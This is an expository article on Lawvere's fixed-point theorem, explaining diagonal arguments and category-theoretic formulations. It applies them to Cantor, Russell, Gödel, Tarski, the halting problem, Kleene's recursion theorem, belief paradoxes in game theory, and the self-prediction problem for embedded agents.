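# Lawvere's fixed-point theorem in logic, game theory and the theory of embedded agents

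## Diagonal arguments, beliefs about beliefs, and agents inside their world

The American mathematician F. William Lawvere published his fixed-point theorem in 1969. It is a result in category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. The theorem isolates a step shared by several famous arguments: Georg Cantor's proof that a set always has more subsets than elements, Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide which programs halt. Lawvere (2006), looking back on the 1969 paper in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, wrote that he had wanted to demystify Gödel's and Tarski's results by deriving them from very simple algebra.

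Lawvere applied his theorem to sets and formulas, and two later lines of work applied it to minds. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, used it to rederive a paradox about what two players in a game can believe about each other. From 2017, AI safety researchers used the theorem to ask what an agent can represent about itself and other agents when it is part of the world it reasons about. Both start from an argument that fits in a table with nine cells.

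### A table and its diagonal

Take three indices, a, b and c, and fill a square table with 0s and 1s in any way at all. For instance:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 1. Flipping each entry gives 1, 0, 0, which is not a row of the table because it differs from row a in column a, from row b in column b and from row c in column c. The flip guarantees these differences, so there is no need to compare whole rows.

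Adding the missing row to the table still leaves a row missing. The new row needs a fourth index d, which also adds a fourth column and so a fourth diagonal cell. Suppose row d reads 1, 0, 0 and then some value v. The flipped diagonal of the larger table also begins 1, 0, 0, but it ends with the opposite of v, so it differs from row d in the last cell. Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, works through a table of the same size and reaches the same conclusion, that the new flipped diagonal differs from each added row at that row's own diagonal entry. For finite tables, counting is enough to show that a row is missing. Here, three columns allow eight different rows, and the original table has only three. The diagonal argument matters for infinite tables, where that kind of counting no longer works. It also produces a particular missing row, which counting does not.

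The argument works for any set X of indices and any set V of values. The table is a function E: X × X → V, where E(x, y) is the entry in row x and column y, and row x is the function that takes each y to E(x, y). The operation on values is a function g: V → V, which in the example is the flip g(v) = 1 − v. The altered diagonal is the function h(y) = g(E(y, y)). If g changes every value, h is not equal to any row, because in column x, row x has E(x, x) while h has g(E(x, x)).

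This works only because the indices of the rows are also the arguments of the functions in them. A table with eight rows and three columns can contain every possible row of 0s and 1s, and no diagonal crosses all eight rows. The changed cells need not lie on the diagonal, though. Yanofsky shows in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that it is enough to pick one cell in each column so that every row contains at least one of them. He then asks, without answering, whether self-reference really plays a role in such proofs. Nothing in the nine-cell table refers to anything, and E(a, a) becomes "self-referential" only when someone reads row a as a description that a gives.

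The argument also needs an operation g with no fixed point, that is, no value v with g(v) = v. The flip has none on {0, 1}. In an introduction for programmers, Milewski contrasts the flip with the function that sends both truth values to "true", which has "true" as a fixed point. If the middle cell of the table is changed from 1 to ½ and g(v) is still 1 − v, the diagonal reads 0, ½, 1. Flipping it gives 1, ½, 0, which is row b. The flipped diagonal can now be a row of the table because ½ is a fixed point of the flip.

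That escape fails for some other operations on the same three values. For example, the operation that sends 0 to ½, ½ to 1 and 1 to 0 has no fixed point. Applied to the same diagonal, it gives ½, 1, 0, which is again missing. V escapes the argument only if *every* permitted operation on it has a fixed point. As Yanofsky notes, any set with two or more elements has a function to itself without a fixed point, so if all functions are permitted, only a one-element V qualifies. But if V is the interval of real numbers from 0 to 1 and only continuous functions are permitted, every operation g has a fixed point, because its graph must meet the line on which input and output are equal. Whether V escapes the argument therefore depends on which functions are permitted, and category theory is a language for making that choice explicit.

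### The vocabulary of maps

A function from a set A to a set B assigns exactly one element of B to each element of A. It is a surjection if it reaches every element of B. The diagonal of the original table sends a to 0 and both b and c to 1, so it is a surjection from {a, b, c} to {0, 1}. The function that sends all three to 1 is not a surjection, because it never reaches 0.

A category consists of objects and morphisms, each of which runs from one object to another. Two morphisms compose into one when the first ends at the object where the second starts. How a long composite is grouped makes no difference, and every object has an identity morphism, which leaves any morphism it is composed with unchanged. Sets and functions form a category. *Introduction to Categories and Categorical Logic* (Abramsky and Tzevelekos, 2011) lists many others, among them topological spaces with continuous maps,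 and partially ordered sets with monotone functions, which never reverse the order. The nine-cell argument fails in the last of these categories. Let 0 lie below 1. Of the four functions from {0, 1} to itself, the identity and the two constant functions are monotone, and each has a fixed point. The fourth, the flip, reverses the order, so it is not a morphism in this category.

Objects of a category need not have elements, so we define their analogue using morphisms. In *Rethinking set theory*, Leinster (2012) explains that elements are a special case of functions, because a function from a one-element set to X just picks out an element of X. The one-element sets are exactly the sets to which every set has exactly one function. Similarly, a terminal object of a category, usually written 1, is an object to which every object has exactly one morphism. A point of X is a morphism 1 → X, and a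 fixed point of g is a point v: 1 → V such that g ∘ v = v.

For sets, points are the same as elements, but in other categories an object may have few points. In an example adapted from Higuchi, the objects are sets with a mirror symmetry and the morphisms are functions that respect the symmetry. Let X have the elements left, centre and right, and let the mirror exchange left and right. A point of X must pick out an element that the mirror leaves in place, so X has only one point, the centre. Let the mirror do nothing on the set {0, 1}. One morphism from X to {0, 1} sends every element to 0, and another sends the centre to 0 and both sides to 1. These morphisms are different but agree at every point of X, which is why careful statements of Lawvere's theorem distinguish agreement at points from equality.

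The product X × Y of two sets is the set of pairs (x, y), together with the two projections that recover x and y from a pair. For the table, X × X has nine elements, one for each cell. In a general category, what makes an object the product of X and Y is that a morphism into it amounts to a morphism into X plus a morphism into Y. The diagonal map X → X × X, which sends x to (x, x), comes from using the identity on X twice. It picks three of the nine cells. With it, the altered diagonal h becomes a chain of three morphisms:

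X → X × X → V → V

The first is the diagonal map, the next is E and the last is g. Defining h this way doesn't require elements, so the same definition works in any category with products.

For sets, the exponential object V^X is the set of all functions from X to V. In the example it has eight elements, the possible rows from 000 to 111. Currying turns a function of two arguments into a function whose values are functions. Leinster calls this just a change of punctuation, from E(x, y) to E(x)(y). Currying the original table gives a function X → V^X that sends each index to its whole row, a to 011, b to 110 and c to 001. This function is not a surjection, because it misses the other five rows, including 100. In a general category, V^X is an object for which currying works in both directions, so that morphisms Z × X → V correspond one to one with morphisms Z → V^X for every object Z. A category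 is cartesian closed if it has a terminal object and every pair of objects has a product and an exponential. Sets and functions form such a category, but topological spaces and continuous maps do not, because some pairs of spaces have no exponential.

Any table can be curried in a cartesian closed category. The demanding assumption in Lawvere's theorem is that the curried function reaches every possible row, and the theorem shows what follows from it.

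### When the indices are minds

Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on what several people choose, and it soon involves beliefs about beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler point out in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* that Ann is rational if her choice is the best one given what she believes about Bob's choice, so to say whether she believes *Bob* is rational, one also has to say what she believes he believes about her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Both win if the result is up and left, or down and right, and otherwise neither gets anything. Each player has a type, a label introduced by the economist John Harsanyi that specifies what a player believes about the other's choice and the other's type. One of Ann's types considers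 only one case possible, in which Bob chooses left and his type expects her to choose down. With this type, Ann must believe that Bob will act against his own interest, since anyone who expects down does better with right. Her belief about his choice alone would not show this. A table can record such beliefs, with a 1 wherever the type in the row considers the type in the column possible. But Ann's types label the rows and Bob's label the columns, while Bob's beliefs about Ann fill a second table, so neither table has a diagonal in the sense the argument needs. Abramsky and Zvesper's work is largely about how to get such a diagonal from the two tables.

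The other setting comes from AI safety. Theories of rational choice usually place the agent outside whatever it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this outsider Alexei and have him play a video game. He acts by pressing buttons and observes the game on a screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent: she lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no clean channels for input and output, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and her parts are of the same kind as everything around her. One difficulty for Emmy is size, since a model of everything would have to include a full model of Emmy. To illustrate another, Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road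 still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong. A larger map would not help, because the builders apply an operation g with no fixed point: for any route v on the map, the road takes a different route g(v). For embedded agents, X can be a collection of agents and E(x, y) the prediction that x makes about y's behaviour. The same agents then label the rows and the columns, so this table, unlike Ann's or Bob's, has a diagonal from the start, where E(x, x) is what x predicts about itself.

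## Lawvere's fixed-point theorem and its proof

Lawvere's theorem concerns tables that contain every possible row. Lawvere stated it for cartesian closed categories, where a table E: X × X → V amounts to a morphism X → V^X that sends each index to its row:

*If some morphism X → V^X is weakly point-surjective, then every morphism g: V → V has a fixed point.*

"Weakly point-surjective" makes "contains every possible row" precise. A morphism e: X → Z is point-surjective if for every point z of Z there is a point x of X with e ∘ x = z. When Z is V^X, its points correspond one to one with the morphisms X → V, so point-surjectivity means that every morphism f: X → V equals the row of some point x. Weak point-surjectivity requires only that for every f there is a point x with E(x, y) = f(y) for every point y of X. We call a table full if it has this weaker property.

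For sets the two conditions are equivalent, because functions that agree at every element are equal. They are not equivalent for sets with a mirror symmetry (an action of the two-element group). Let X and V both be the set {left, centre, right} from the earlier example, whose only point is the centre. A morphism X → V therefore sends the centre to the centre. It can send left to any of the three elements, and the symmetry then determines where it sends right. So there are three morphisms from X to V: the identity, the exchange of left and right, and the constant function with value centre.

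Suppose instead that all nine cells of the table contain "centre". The row of the centre is then the constant function. The other two morphisms are missing, so the table is not point-surjective. But it is full, because morphisms are compared only at the centre, where all three have the same value. The theorem's conclusion holds, since every morphism V → V fixes the centre.

*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion (2017)* compares a weak point-surjection to "pointwise cartesian closure", because the points of X play the role that the points of V^X play in a cartesian closed category, but only with respect to values at points. Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, goes further and argues that the theorem only ever concerns values at points. Treating morphisms that agree at every point as equal still gives a category with finite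 products, whose objects are sets with some structure. Lawvere's theorem for the original category is then a theorem about this simpler one. Yanofsky's version for sets and functions therefore loses no real generality, as long as one keeps track of which functions the structure permits.

Lawvere's theorem fails if surjectivity is weakened to requiring only that the map X → V^X be an epimorphism. An epimorphism is a morphism e such that p ∘ e = q ∘ e only when p = q. For sets, the epimorphisms are exactly the surjections, but for many spaces the image of an epimorphism only has to come arbitrarily close to every point of the target. The nLab entry *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* gives a counterexample in which V is a circle and X is the set of natural numbers, so each row is an infinite sequence of points on the circle. The sequences of rational angles that are eventually zero can be listed,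 and for any given sequence, some sequence in the list matches any finite number of its terms to any accuracy. Using the listed sequences as the rows gives an epimorphism X → V^X, but a quarter turn of the circle has no fixed point. The proof fails here because the table only approximates the row that the proof needs and does not contain it.

### The proof

Suppose the table E is full, and let g: V → V be any morphism.

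1. Form the altered diagonal, h(x) = g(E(x, x)).
2. Because the table is full, there is a point a whose row agrees with h, so that E(a, y) = h(y) for every point y.
3. Let y be a. Line 2 gives E(a, a) = h(a), and line 1 gives h(a) = g(E(a, a)).

So E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), which means that E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

For Abramsky and Zvesper, the crucial idea is that h is described in two ways, by its definition and by its place in the table. The definition uses the diagonal cell E(y, y), and the place in the table gives the cell E(a, y) in row a. These are the same cell only when y = a, and there the equation between the two descriptions becomes an equation about a single value. Abramsky and Zvesper also point out that the proof is constructive. Given a, one can find the fixed point by looking up E(a, a).

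Lawvere also put the theorem in the form of two statements that cannot both be true of the same V:

- some X has a full table with values in V;
- some g: V → V has no fixed point.

If a table with values in V is full, then every g has a fixed point. The contrapositive is that if some g has no fixed point, then no table with values in V is full, however large X may be. In that case, the proof supplies a missing row, namely h. Lawvere remarked that the contrapositive is the familiar diagonal argument. Cantor's theorem is the case where V = {0, 1} and g is the flip.

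### Why ordinary sets give only trivial full tables

The first reading is almost useless for ordinary sets because, as Higuchi proves, if all functions are permitted, a full table exists exactly when X has at least one element and V has exactly one.

Suppose V has two distinct elements v₀ and v₁, and let g send v₀ to v₁ and everything else to v₀. Then g has no fixed point, so no table with values in V is full. If V is empty, a table exists only if X is empty too. In that case there is exactly one function from X to V, the empty function, but X has no element whose row it could be, so the table is not full. If V has one element, there is only one function from X to V, and every element of X has it as its row, so the table is full whenever X has an element.

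In his talk *Classically laughable theorems*, Bauer (2026) took Lawvere's theorem as his first example. A classically laughable theorem has a proof that does not use the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or not true. The theorem has only trivial instances in ordinary mathematics but has nontrivial ones in other settings. Bauer exempted the contrapositive of Lawvere's theorem because it yields Cantor's theorem, which is not trivial.

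The argument about v₀ and v₁ depends on two conditions that can fail outside ordinary set theory. First, g must be a permitted map, but a category of structured sets may exclude it. Second, the definition of g divides V into v₀ and everything else, which may not be possible without excluded middle. Each of these failures leads to full tables with more than one value.

### A full table for continuous functions on a powerset

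Let X and V both be P(ℕ), the set of all sets of natural numbers, and allow only Scott-continuous functions, named after the logician Dana Scott. A function f from P(ℕ) to itself is Scott-continuous if, for every number n and set B, n ∈ f(B) exactly when n ∈ f(F) for some finite F ⊆ B. This means that each number in the output is there because of finitely many numbers in the input.

Such a function amounts to a collection of instructions of the form "if the input contains all of F, put n in the output", or F → n for short. There are countably many finite sets F and countably many numbers n, so every instruction can have a number of its own. A set A of natural numbers then doubles as a set of instructions. Let E(A, B) be the output that these instructions give on the input B:

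E(A, B) = {n : A contains the number of F → n for some finite F ⊆ B}

E is Scott-continuous in both arguments, because each number in the output requires only one instruction from A and finitely many elements of B. The table is also full. Given a Scott-continuous f, let A be the set of numbers of all instructions F → n with n ∈ f(F). Since f is continuous, E(A, B) = f(B) for every B, so f is row A. Higuchi works through the same construction with explicit numerical codes.

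By Lawvere's theorem, every Scott-continuous function from P(ℕ) to itself has a fixed point. Take g(B) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ B}, which adds 2 to every number in B and then puts in 0. The altered diagonal is h(B) = g(E(B, B)), and the set a from the proof contains the number of F → n whenever n ∈ h(F). Its contents can be worked out a piece at a time:

- With no instructions and no input there is no output, so h(∅) = g(∅) = {0}. Hence a contains the number of ∅ → 0. Call this number p.
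- The set {p}, applied to itself, gives {0}, so h({p}) = g({0}) = {0, 2}. Hence a contains the number of {p} → 2. Call this number q.
- The set {p, q}, applied to itself, gives {0, 2}, so h({p, q}) = {0, 2, 4}. Hence a contains the number of {p, q} → 4.

Since p and q both belong to a, applying a to itself triggers all three instructions and puts 0, 2 and 4 in the output. Continuing this way gives all the even numbers. E(a, a) contains nothing else, because it is a fixed point of g and the set of even numbers is the only one. Any fixed point must contain 0, cannot contain 1, and contains n + 2 exactly when it contains n.

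In contrast to the one-element case, P(ℕ) has uncountably many elements. The function that sends each set to its complement has no fixed point, but it is not Scott-continuous, because adding numbers to the input removes numbers from the output. The theorem also shows that the function built from v₀ and v₁ is not continuous here, whichever two sets one chooses. Counting helps explain how a full table is possible. A Scott-continuous function is determined by its values at finite sets, so there are no more such functions than there are sets of natural numbers, while there are far more arbitrary functions from P(ℕ) to itself.

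### Full tables without excluded middle

In the powerset example, we select the continuous functions from a larger collection of functions. Bauer (2017), in *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability*, works in a topos where that larger collection does not exist. A topos is a category rich enough to serve as a universe of sets, and its internal logic need not include excluded middle. Bauer's main example is the effective topos, a universe built from computation, in which every function from ℕ to ℕ is computable.

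One axiom that holds in the effective topos is that ℕ has only countably many countable subsets. For ordinary sets this is false, since every subset of ℕ is countable and there are uncountably many of them. In the effective topos it expresses the fact that a single program can list all the programs that list sets of numbers. From this axiom and two others, Bauer shows that both V and V^ℕ are countable for a large class of partially ordered sets V. Each of these sets has a least element, a limit for every increasing sequence, and a countable part that generates the rest. Since V^ℕ is countable, there is a surjection ℕ → V^ℕ, which is a full table indexed by the natural numbers. Every function V → V therefore has a fixed point, with no restriction on which functions are allowed. Bauer also proves that for the best-behaved of these sets every function is continuous.

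Dropping excluded middle alone does not produce such an example. Anything provable without that law also holds for ordinary sets, where the singleton result rules out any V with more than one element. Bauer therefore needs an axiom that contradicts ordinary set theory.

### How little the proof uses

For each g, the proof needs only one row, the one that equals the diagonal altered by g. The nine-cell table with ½ in the middle has only three of the 27 possible rows of 0s, ½s and 1s, but one of them is its flipped diagonal, which is enough to give the flip a fixed point. Yanofsky observed that the proof applies fullness only to functions built the same way as h. Roberts fixes a single g and assumes only that some row equals the diagonal altered by g.

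This minimal assumption is equivalent to the conclusion, in that g has a fixed point exactly when some table with at least one index contains its own diagonal, as altered by g, as a row. If g has a fixed point v, then a table filled entirely with v has an altered diagonal that is also v throughout, so the altered diagonal is one of the rows. The stronger assumption of a full table is useful because one can sometimes prove it without knowing any fixed points, as with the instructions on P(ℕ).

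Exponentials are also unnecessary. V^X appears in the statement of the theorem, but the proof uses only the table E: X × X → V. Lawvere accordingly gave a second version for any category with finite products, including a terminal object:

*If for every morphism f: X → V there is a point x with E(x, y) = f(y) for every point y, then every morphism g: V → V has a fixed point.*

This version covers topological spaces, where some exponentials do not exist. Lawvere first derived it by embedding the category in a larger, cartesian closed one, then called that derivation "somewhat ridiculous" because the direct proof is just as simple. He still thought cartesian closed categories were the natural setting, because seeing the condition on E as a kind of surjectivity requires thinking of E as a family of functions.

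Abramsky and Zvesper noted in passing that even products are more than the proof needs, and Roberts worked out how much more. The proof never uses the projections that come with a product. It does not use the fact that (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) are essentially the same either. Roberts replaces the product with an operation # that combines any two objects into a third, and any two morphisms into a morphism between the combined objects. A chosen object t takes over from the terminal object, so that a "point" of X is now a morphism t → X. Each object X also has a diagonal morphism δ_X: X → X # X, which has to be compatible with the other morphisms. For a point a of X, this means

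δ_X ∘ a = (a # a) ∘ δ_t

In words, picking out a and then copying it gives the same result as copying t and then picking out a twice. The proof requires this equation to show that the diagonal entry at a is the entry in row a, column a. The equation always holds for products of sets.

One of Roberts's examples uses countably infinite sets and permits only finite-to-one functions, which take each value at only finitely many arguments. The projection from ℕ × ℕ to its first coordinate is not permitted, because infinitely many pairs have the first coordinate 0. Pairs therefore do not form a product in this category, and the original theorem does not apply directly. The diagonal argument still works, though, because the function sending x to (x, x) is permitted. For any finite-to-one table E: X × X → ℕ, the function h(x) = E(x, x) + 1 is also finite-to-one, and for every x, it differs from row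 x of the table at the argument x. So no finite-to-one table has every finite-to-one function from X to ℕ among its rows.

In logic, a projection corresponds to discarding an assumption, and the diagonal corresponds to using one twice. Lawvere's argument needs the diagonal but not the projections. There is a similar result in combinatory logic, which builds functions out of a few basic operations. Raymond Smullyan asked whether composition and duplication alone are enough to build an operator that finds fixed points, and a solution by Statman, which Roberts quotes, shows that they are. But copying is not always available. In the categories that physicists use for quantum theory, a compatible diagonal on every object would amount to a uniform way of cloning states, which puts severe constraints on the category. Roberts therefore notes that the argument requires compatibility only for the points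 of the object X.

### Existence and a uniform method

Lawvere's theorem gives a fixed point for each g separately, but it does not imply that the category contains a morphism V^V → V that takes every g to one of its fixed points. E(a, a) is easy to find once one has a, so the difficulty lies in choosing a. Fullness guarantees that a suitable index exists for each g, but the category may contain no morphism that takes each g to such an index.

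On P(ℕ) it does, because the set of instructions for a Scott-continuous f depends Scott-continuously on f. The steps from g to h, from h to a and from a to E(a, a) are therefore all Scott-continuous, and together they form a single Scott-continuous operator that finds a fixed point for every g. Roberts proves a general version, which assumes a morphism V^X → X that sends each function to an index whose row is that function. The same construction appears in the untyped lambda calculus, a formal language in which any term can be applied to any term, including itself. Let E(x, y) be x applied to y. Given g, let a be the term that takes x to g applied to E(x, x). Then E(a, a) is a fixed point of g. Turning this expression into a function of g gives the Y combinator, a single term that finds a fixed point for every term. The nLab entry lists such operators among the theorem's positive applications.

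Every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, but no method of choosing a fixed point for each function is continuous. For a small number s, let g_s add s to its input and cut off the result at 0 and 1. If s is positive, the only fixed point of g_s is 1. If s is negative, the only one is 0. At s = 0 the function is the identity, and every number in the interval is a fixed point. As s increases through 0, g_s changes continuously, but its fixed point jumps from 0 to 1.

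Suppose some space X had a full table of continuous functions into this interval. For each s there would be an index a_s whose row was the diagonal altered by g_s, and E(a_s, a_s) would be a fixed point of g_s. If a_s varied continuously with s, so would the fixed point, which is impossible. The choice of index would therefore have to be discontinuous. Roberts allows for this by treating the functions g as isolated points, so that any choice of index counts as continuous. In one of his interpretations, an oracle supplies g as the input, and the index is the output. None of this rules out a full table, and whether one exists is Garrabrant's question about a space of agents.

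## Cantor, Russell, Gödel, Tarski and Turing as cases of the theorem

To apply Lawvere's theorem, one chooses X, V, E and g, then shows that the table contains the row required for the proof, or would contain it under some further assumption. Showing this takes one line for Cantor's theorem, but for Gödel's it takes a detailed study of what arithmetic can express.

### Subsets and sets

Let X be any set, and suppose each element x is assigned a subset S_x of X. Let E(x, y) = 1 if y ∈ S_x and 0 otherwise, so that row x describes S_x, and let g swap 0 and 1. The missing row describes the set {y ∈ X : y ∉ S_y}, so no assignment reaches every subset. Applying the theorem only requires identifying subsets of X with functions X → {0, 1}. This table comes from Cantor. Yanofsky quotes a translation of the original proof, in which Cantor takes a function φ(x, z) of two variables and forms a function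 that differs from φ(x, x) at every x.

For Russell's paradox, X consists of all sets, and E(x, y) = 1 if y ∈ x. The missing row describes the sets that are not members of themselves. Early set theorists assumed that every property determines a set, which would put this row in the table. Since the flip has no fixed point, the assumption is false. In standard set theory, a property can only select elements from a given set A. The set R = {y ∈ A : y ∉ y} exists, but it cannot belong to A, because if it did, R would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. So no set contains every set. For this case, Lawvere used the version of his theorem without exponentials.

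### Truth and provability in arithmetic

Let T be a theory of arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic. Gödel gave every formula a code number, which turns statements about formulas into statements about numbers. Let X be the natural numbers. If c is the code of a formula with one free variable, let E(c, n) be the sentence formed by replacing the variable with n. For example, if c is the code of "y is even", then E(c, 7) is the sentence "7 is even". For any other c, let E(c, n) be some fixed sentence. The values of E are sentences, and two of them count as the same if T proves them equivalent. Let g be negation. If T is consistent, no sentence is provably equivalent to its own negation, so g has no fixed point.

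The permitted functions from X to V are those that formulas define. Every formula has a code, so every permitted function is a row of the table E. Lawvere's theorem then implies that the table itself is not a permitted map, which means that no formula sat(c, n) is provably equivalent to E(c, n) for all c and n.

Tarski's theorem takes one more step. A truth predicate would be a formula True such that T proves True(⌜σ⌝) ↔ σ for every sentence σ, where ⌜σ⌝ is the code of σ. Suppose T can also express substitution, the operation sub that takes c and n to the code of E(c, n). Then True(sub(c, n)) would be provably equivalent to E(c, n), which is impossible. So T has no truth predicate for all its own sentences, although Higuchi notes that there can still be one that covers a restricted class of sentences or belongs to a stronger language. Lawvere assumed, rather than proved, that T can express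 substitution. The proof is a long exercise in arithmetic.

Lawvere derived Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from Tarski's. Suppose that a formula Pr represents provability in a theory T, meaning that T proves Pr(⌜σ⌝) exactly when T proves σ, and that T is consistent and complete, so it proves or refutes every sentence, but never both. If T proves σ, it also proves Pr(⌜σ⌝). If T refutes σ, it does not prove σ, so it does not prove Pr(⌜σ⌝), and by completeness it refutes Pr(⌜σ⌝). Either way, T proves that σ and Pr(⌜σ⌝) are equivalent. That makes Pr a truth predicate, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. So if T is consistent, it is not complete.

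### The diagonal lemma

Lawvere's argument shows that T leaves some sentence undecided, but it does not produce one. Gödel's own method does, and its central step is now known as the diagonal lemma:

*For every formula α(y) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ α(⌜G⌝).*

Higuchi gives the standard construction. Let d(n) = sub(n, n), the code of the sentence formed by substituting n into the formula with code n.

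1. Let β(v) be the formula "α holds of d(v)".
2. Let e be the code of β.
3. Let G be the sentence β(e).

By the definition of d, the number d(e) is the code of the sentence β(e), which is G, and T can prove this. Since G is the sentence "α holds of d(e)", T proves that G is equivalent to α(⌜G⌝). In the table, the diagonal entry for a formula is the formula applied to its own code. The operation g takes a sentence σ to α(⌜σ⌝), and β gives the row for the altered diagonal.

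Taking "y is not true" for α(y) gives another proof of Tarski's theorem, because G would be equivalent to the statement that G is not true. Taking "y is not provable", or ¬Pr(y), gives Gödel's sentence. The diagonal lemma only shows that T proves G ↔ ¬Pr(⌜G⌝). The rest of the proof depends on facts about proofs:

- If T proved G, that proof would be a finite text, which T could check. So T would prove Pr(⌜G⌝), which is equivalent to ¬G, and T would be inconsistent.
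- If T proved ¬G, it would prove Pr(⌜G⌝), even though no proof of G exists. Consistency does not rule this out. Higuchi therefore assumes that T is Σ₁-sound, which means that T never wrongly proves that there is a number with some mechanically checkable property.

For the usual provability formula, Lawvere's requirement that T prove Pr(⌜σ⌝) *only* when it proves σ involves the same kind of assumption. J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough with a different α, roughly "every proof of y comes after a proof of the negation of y". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that T cannot prove its own consistency, follows less directly from the diagonal argument. Lawvere thought that extending his approach to it might require a specific relation between formulas and their numbers.

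Gödel's sentence G also shows why it matters that Lawvere's theorem compares rows only at points. For each particular number y, T proves both "y is not the code of a proof of G" and "y = y". But T does not prove that the two formulas are equivalent for all y, since that would amount to proving G. The formulas therefore define different morphisms that agree at every point.

### Programs and halting

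Number all programs that take a natural number as input, and let E(e, n) be 1 if program e halts on input n and 0 if it runs forever. Suppose, for illustration, that the list starts as follows:

| Program | input 0 | input 1 | input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: always halts | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| 1: halts on even inputs only | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 2: never halts | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The flipped diagonal begins 0, 1, 1, and its entry at n is 1 exactly when program n does not halt on input n. By Cantor's argument, it is not a row, so no program halts on exactly the inputs where it has a 1.

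Now suppose that some program H could decide halting, so that it always stops and outputs E(e, n) when given e and n. We could then write a program p that, given n, runs H on (n, n), stops if the output is 0, and loops forever if the output is 1. Program p halts on n exactly when program n does not halt on n, so its row would be the missing one. Given its own number, p would halt exactly when it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

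In *Lawvere's Theorem*, Reinhart and Stengele (2022) put this into Lawvere's form by permitting only total computable functions, which are computed by programs that halt on every input. If H existed, E would be a permitted map. Its table would be full, because every total computable f: ℕ → {0, 1} is the row of a program that computes f(n), halts if the result is 1 and loops if it is 0. But the flip is computable and has no fixed point, so E is not a permitted map. As with satisfaction, the table contains every permitted row, but the table as a whole cannot be computed.

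### Why partial functions can be listed and total ones cannot

Each program e computes a partial function φ_e, where φ_e(n) is undefined if e does not halt on n. An interpreter is a program that takes e and n and runs program e on n. It computes U(e, n) = φ_e(n), so U is a computable table whose rows are all the partial computable functions.

The diagonal argument does not rule out this table, because entries can be undefined. Let h(n) = U(n, n) + 1. A program can compute h by running program n on n and adding 1 to the result, so h is row k for some k, and U(k, k) = U(k, k) + 1. No number satisfies this equation, but it holds because both sides are undefined. To run program k on k, the computer first has to run program k on k, and so on without end. "Undefined" is a fixed point of adding 1, just as ½ was a fixed point of the flip in the nine-cell table.

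Every other computable operation g on results also has a fixed point. If g gives no result when its input computation never finishes, then "undefined" is a fixed point. If g gives some result v in that case, it has not used the value of its input, so it gives v for every input, and v is a fixed point. An operation that turned "undefined" into 0 and every number into 1 would have no fixed point, but computing it would require recognising that a computation will never finish.

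This escape is not available for total functions. Suppose a total computable table F had every total computable function ℕ → ℕ among its rows. Then F(n, n) + 1 would always be defined and computable, and it would differ from each row n at n. So any computable list of total functions leaves out a total computable function. For example, a program can list the primitive recursive functions, which can be computed using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Adding 1 to each diagonal value of this list gives a function that is computable but not primitive recursive. Karimi and Salehi (2013), in *Diagonalizing by Fixed-Points*, instead add 1 to the largest value at n among the functions up to number n. The resulting function eventually exceeds every function on the list.

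### Programs that can use their own text

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem is a positive result about the same programs. For every total computable function f: ℕ → ℕ, there is a number e such that programs e and f(e) compute the same function (φ_e = φ_{f(e)}). In other words, any computable way of rewriting programs leaves the behavior of at least one program unchanged.

For the table, let E(x, y) be the function computed by the program whose number is φ_x(y). For each y, a program can compute the diagonal entry E(y, y) on input z by running program y on y, treating the output as the number of a program, and running that program on z. Let q(y) be the number of the program that does this. Since f and q are total and computable, some program b computes f(q(y)) for each y. Then φ_b(b) = f(q(b)), so program q(b) computes the same function as program f(q(b)), and e = q(b) is the number we wanted.

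The theorem gives a number e for which programs e and f(e) compute the same function, though e and f(e) may be different numbers. If f(n) = n + 1, for example, they always differ, so two consecutively numbered programs compute the same function. If f(n) is instead the number of a program that prints n whatever its input, the theorem gives a program e that prints its own number. Yanofsky connects this with John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines.

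The same calculation produces programs that print their own text. Here is one in the language Python:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

Let E(s, t) be s % t, which in Python inserts the string t into the template s. Let a be the template between the outer quotation marks. In a, `%r` is replaced by the inserted string in quotation marks, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign. For any template t, E(a, t) is therefore a program that assigns t to the variable s and then prints t % t, which is the diagonal entry E(t, t). When t = a, the program E(a, a) prints itself, and this program is the line above.

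Kleene's theorem also implies an impossibility result, Rice's theorem. It states that no program can decide, from the number of another program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. Suppose some program could decide a property that only some computable functions have, such as always returning zero. Then a computable function f could send every program with the property to one fixed program without it, and every other program to one fixed program with it. φ_e and φ_{f(e)} would then differ for every e, which contradicts Kleene's theorem.

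### What Yanofsky's survey added

Lawvere's 1969 paper covered Cantor, Russell, satisfaction, truth and incompleteness. Yanofsky thought many people had overlooked the paper, and his 2003 survey restated the theorem without category theory and added many cases, including the halting problem, the diagonal lemma, Rosser's theorem, Kleene's theorem and Rice's theorem. He also generalised the theorem to cells off the diagonal, and used this in a proof that P and NP differ for machines with access to a certain set B. In that proof, the altered cell in the column for a word w is in the row whose number is the length of w.

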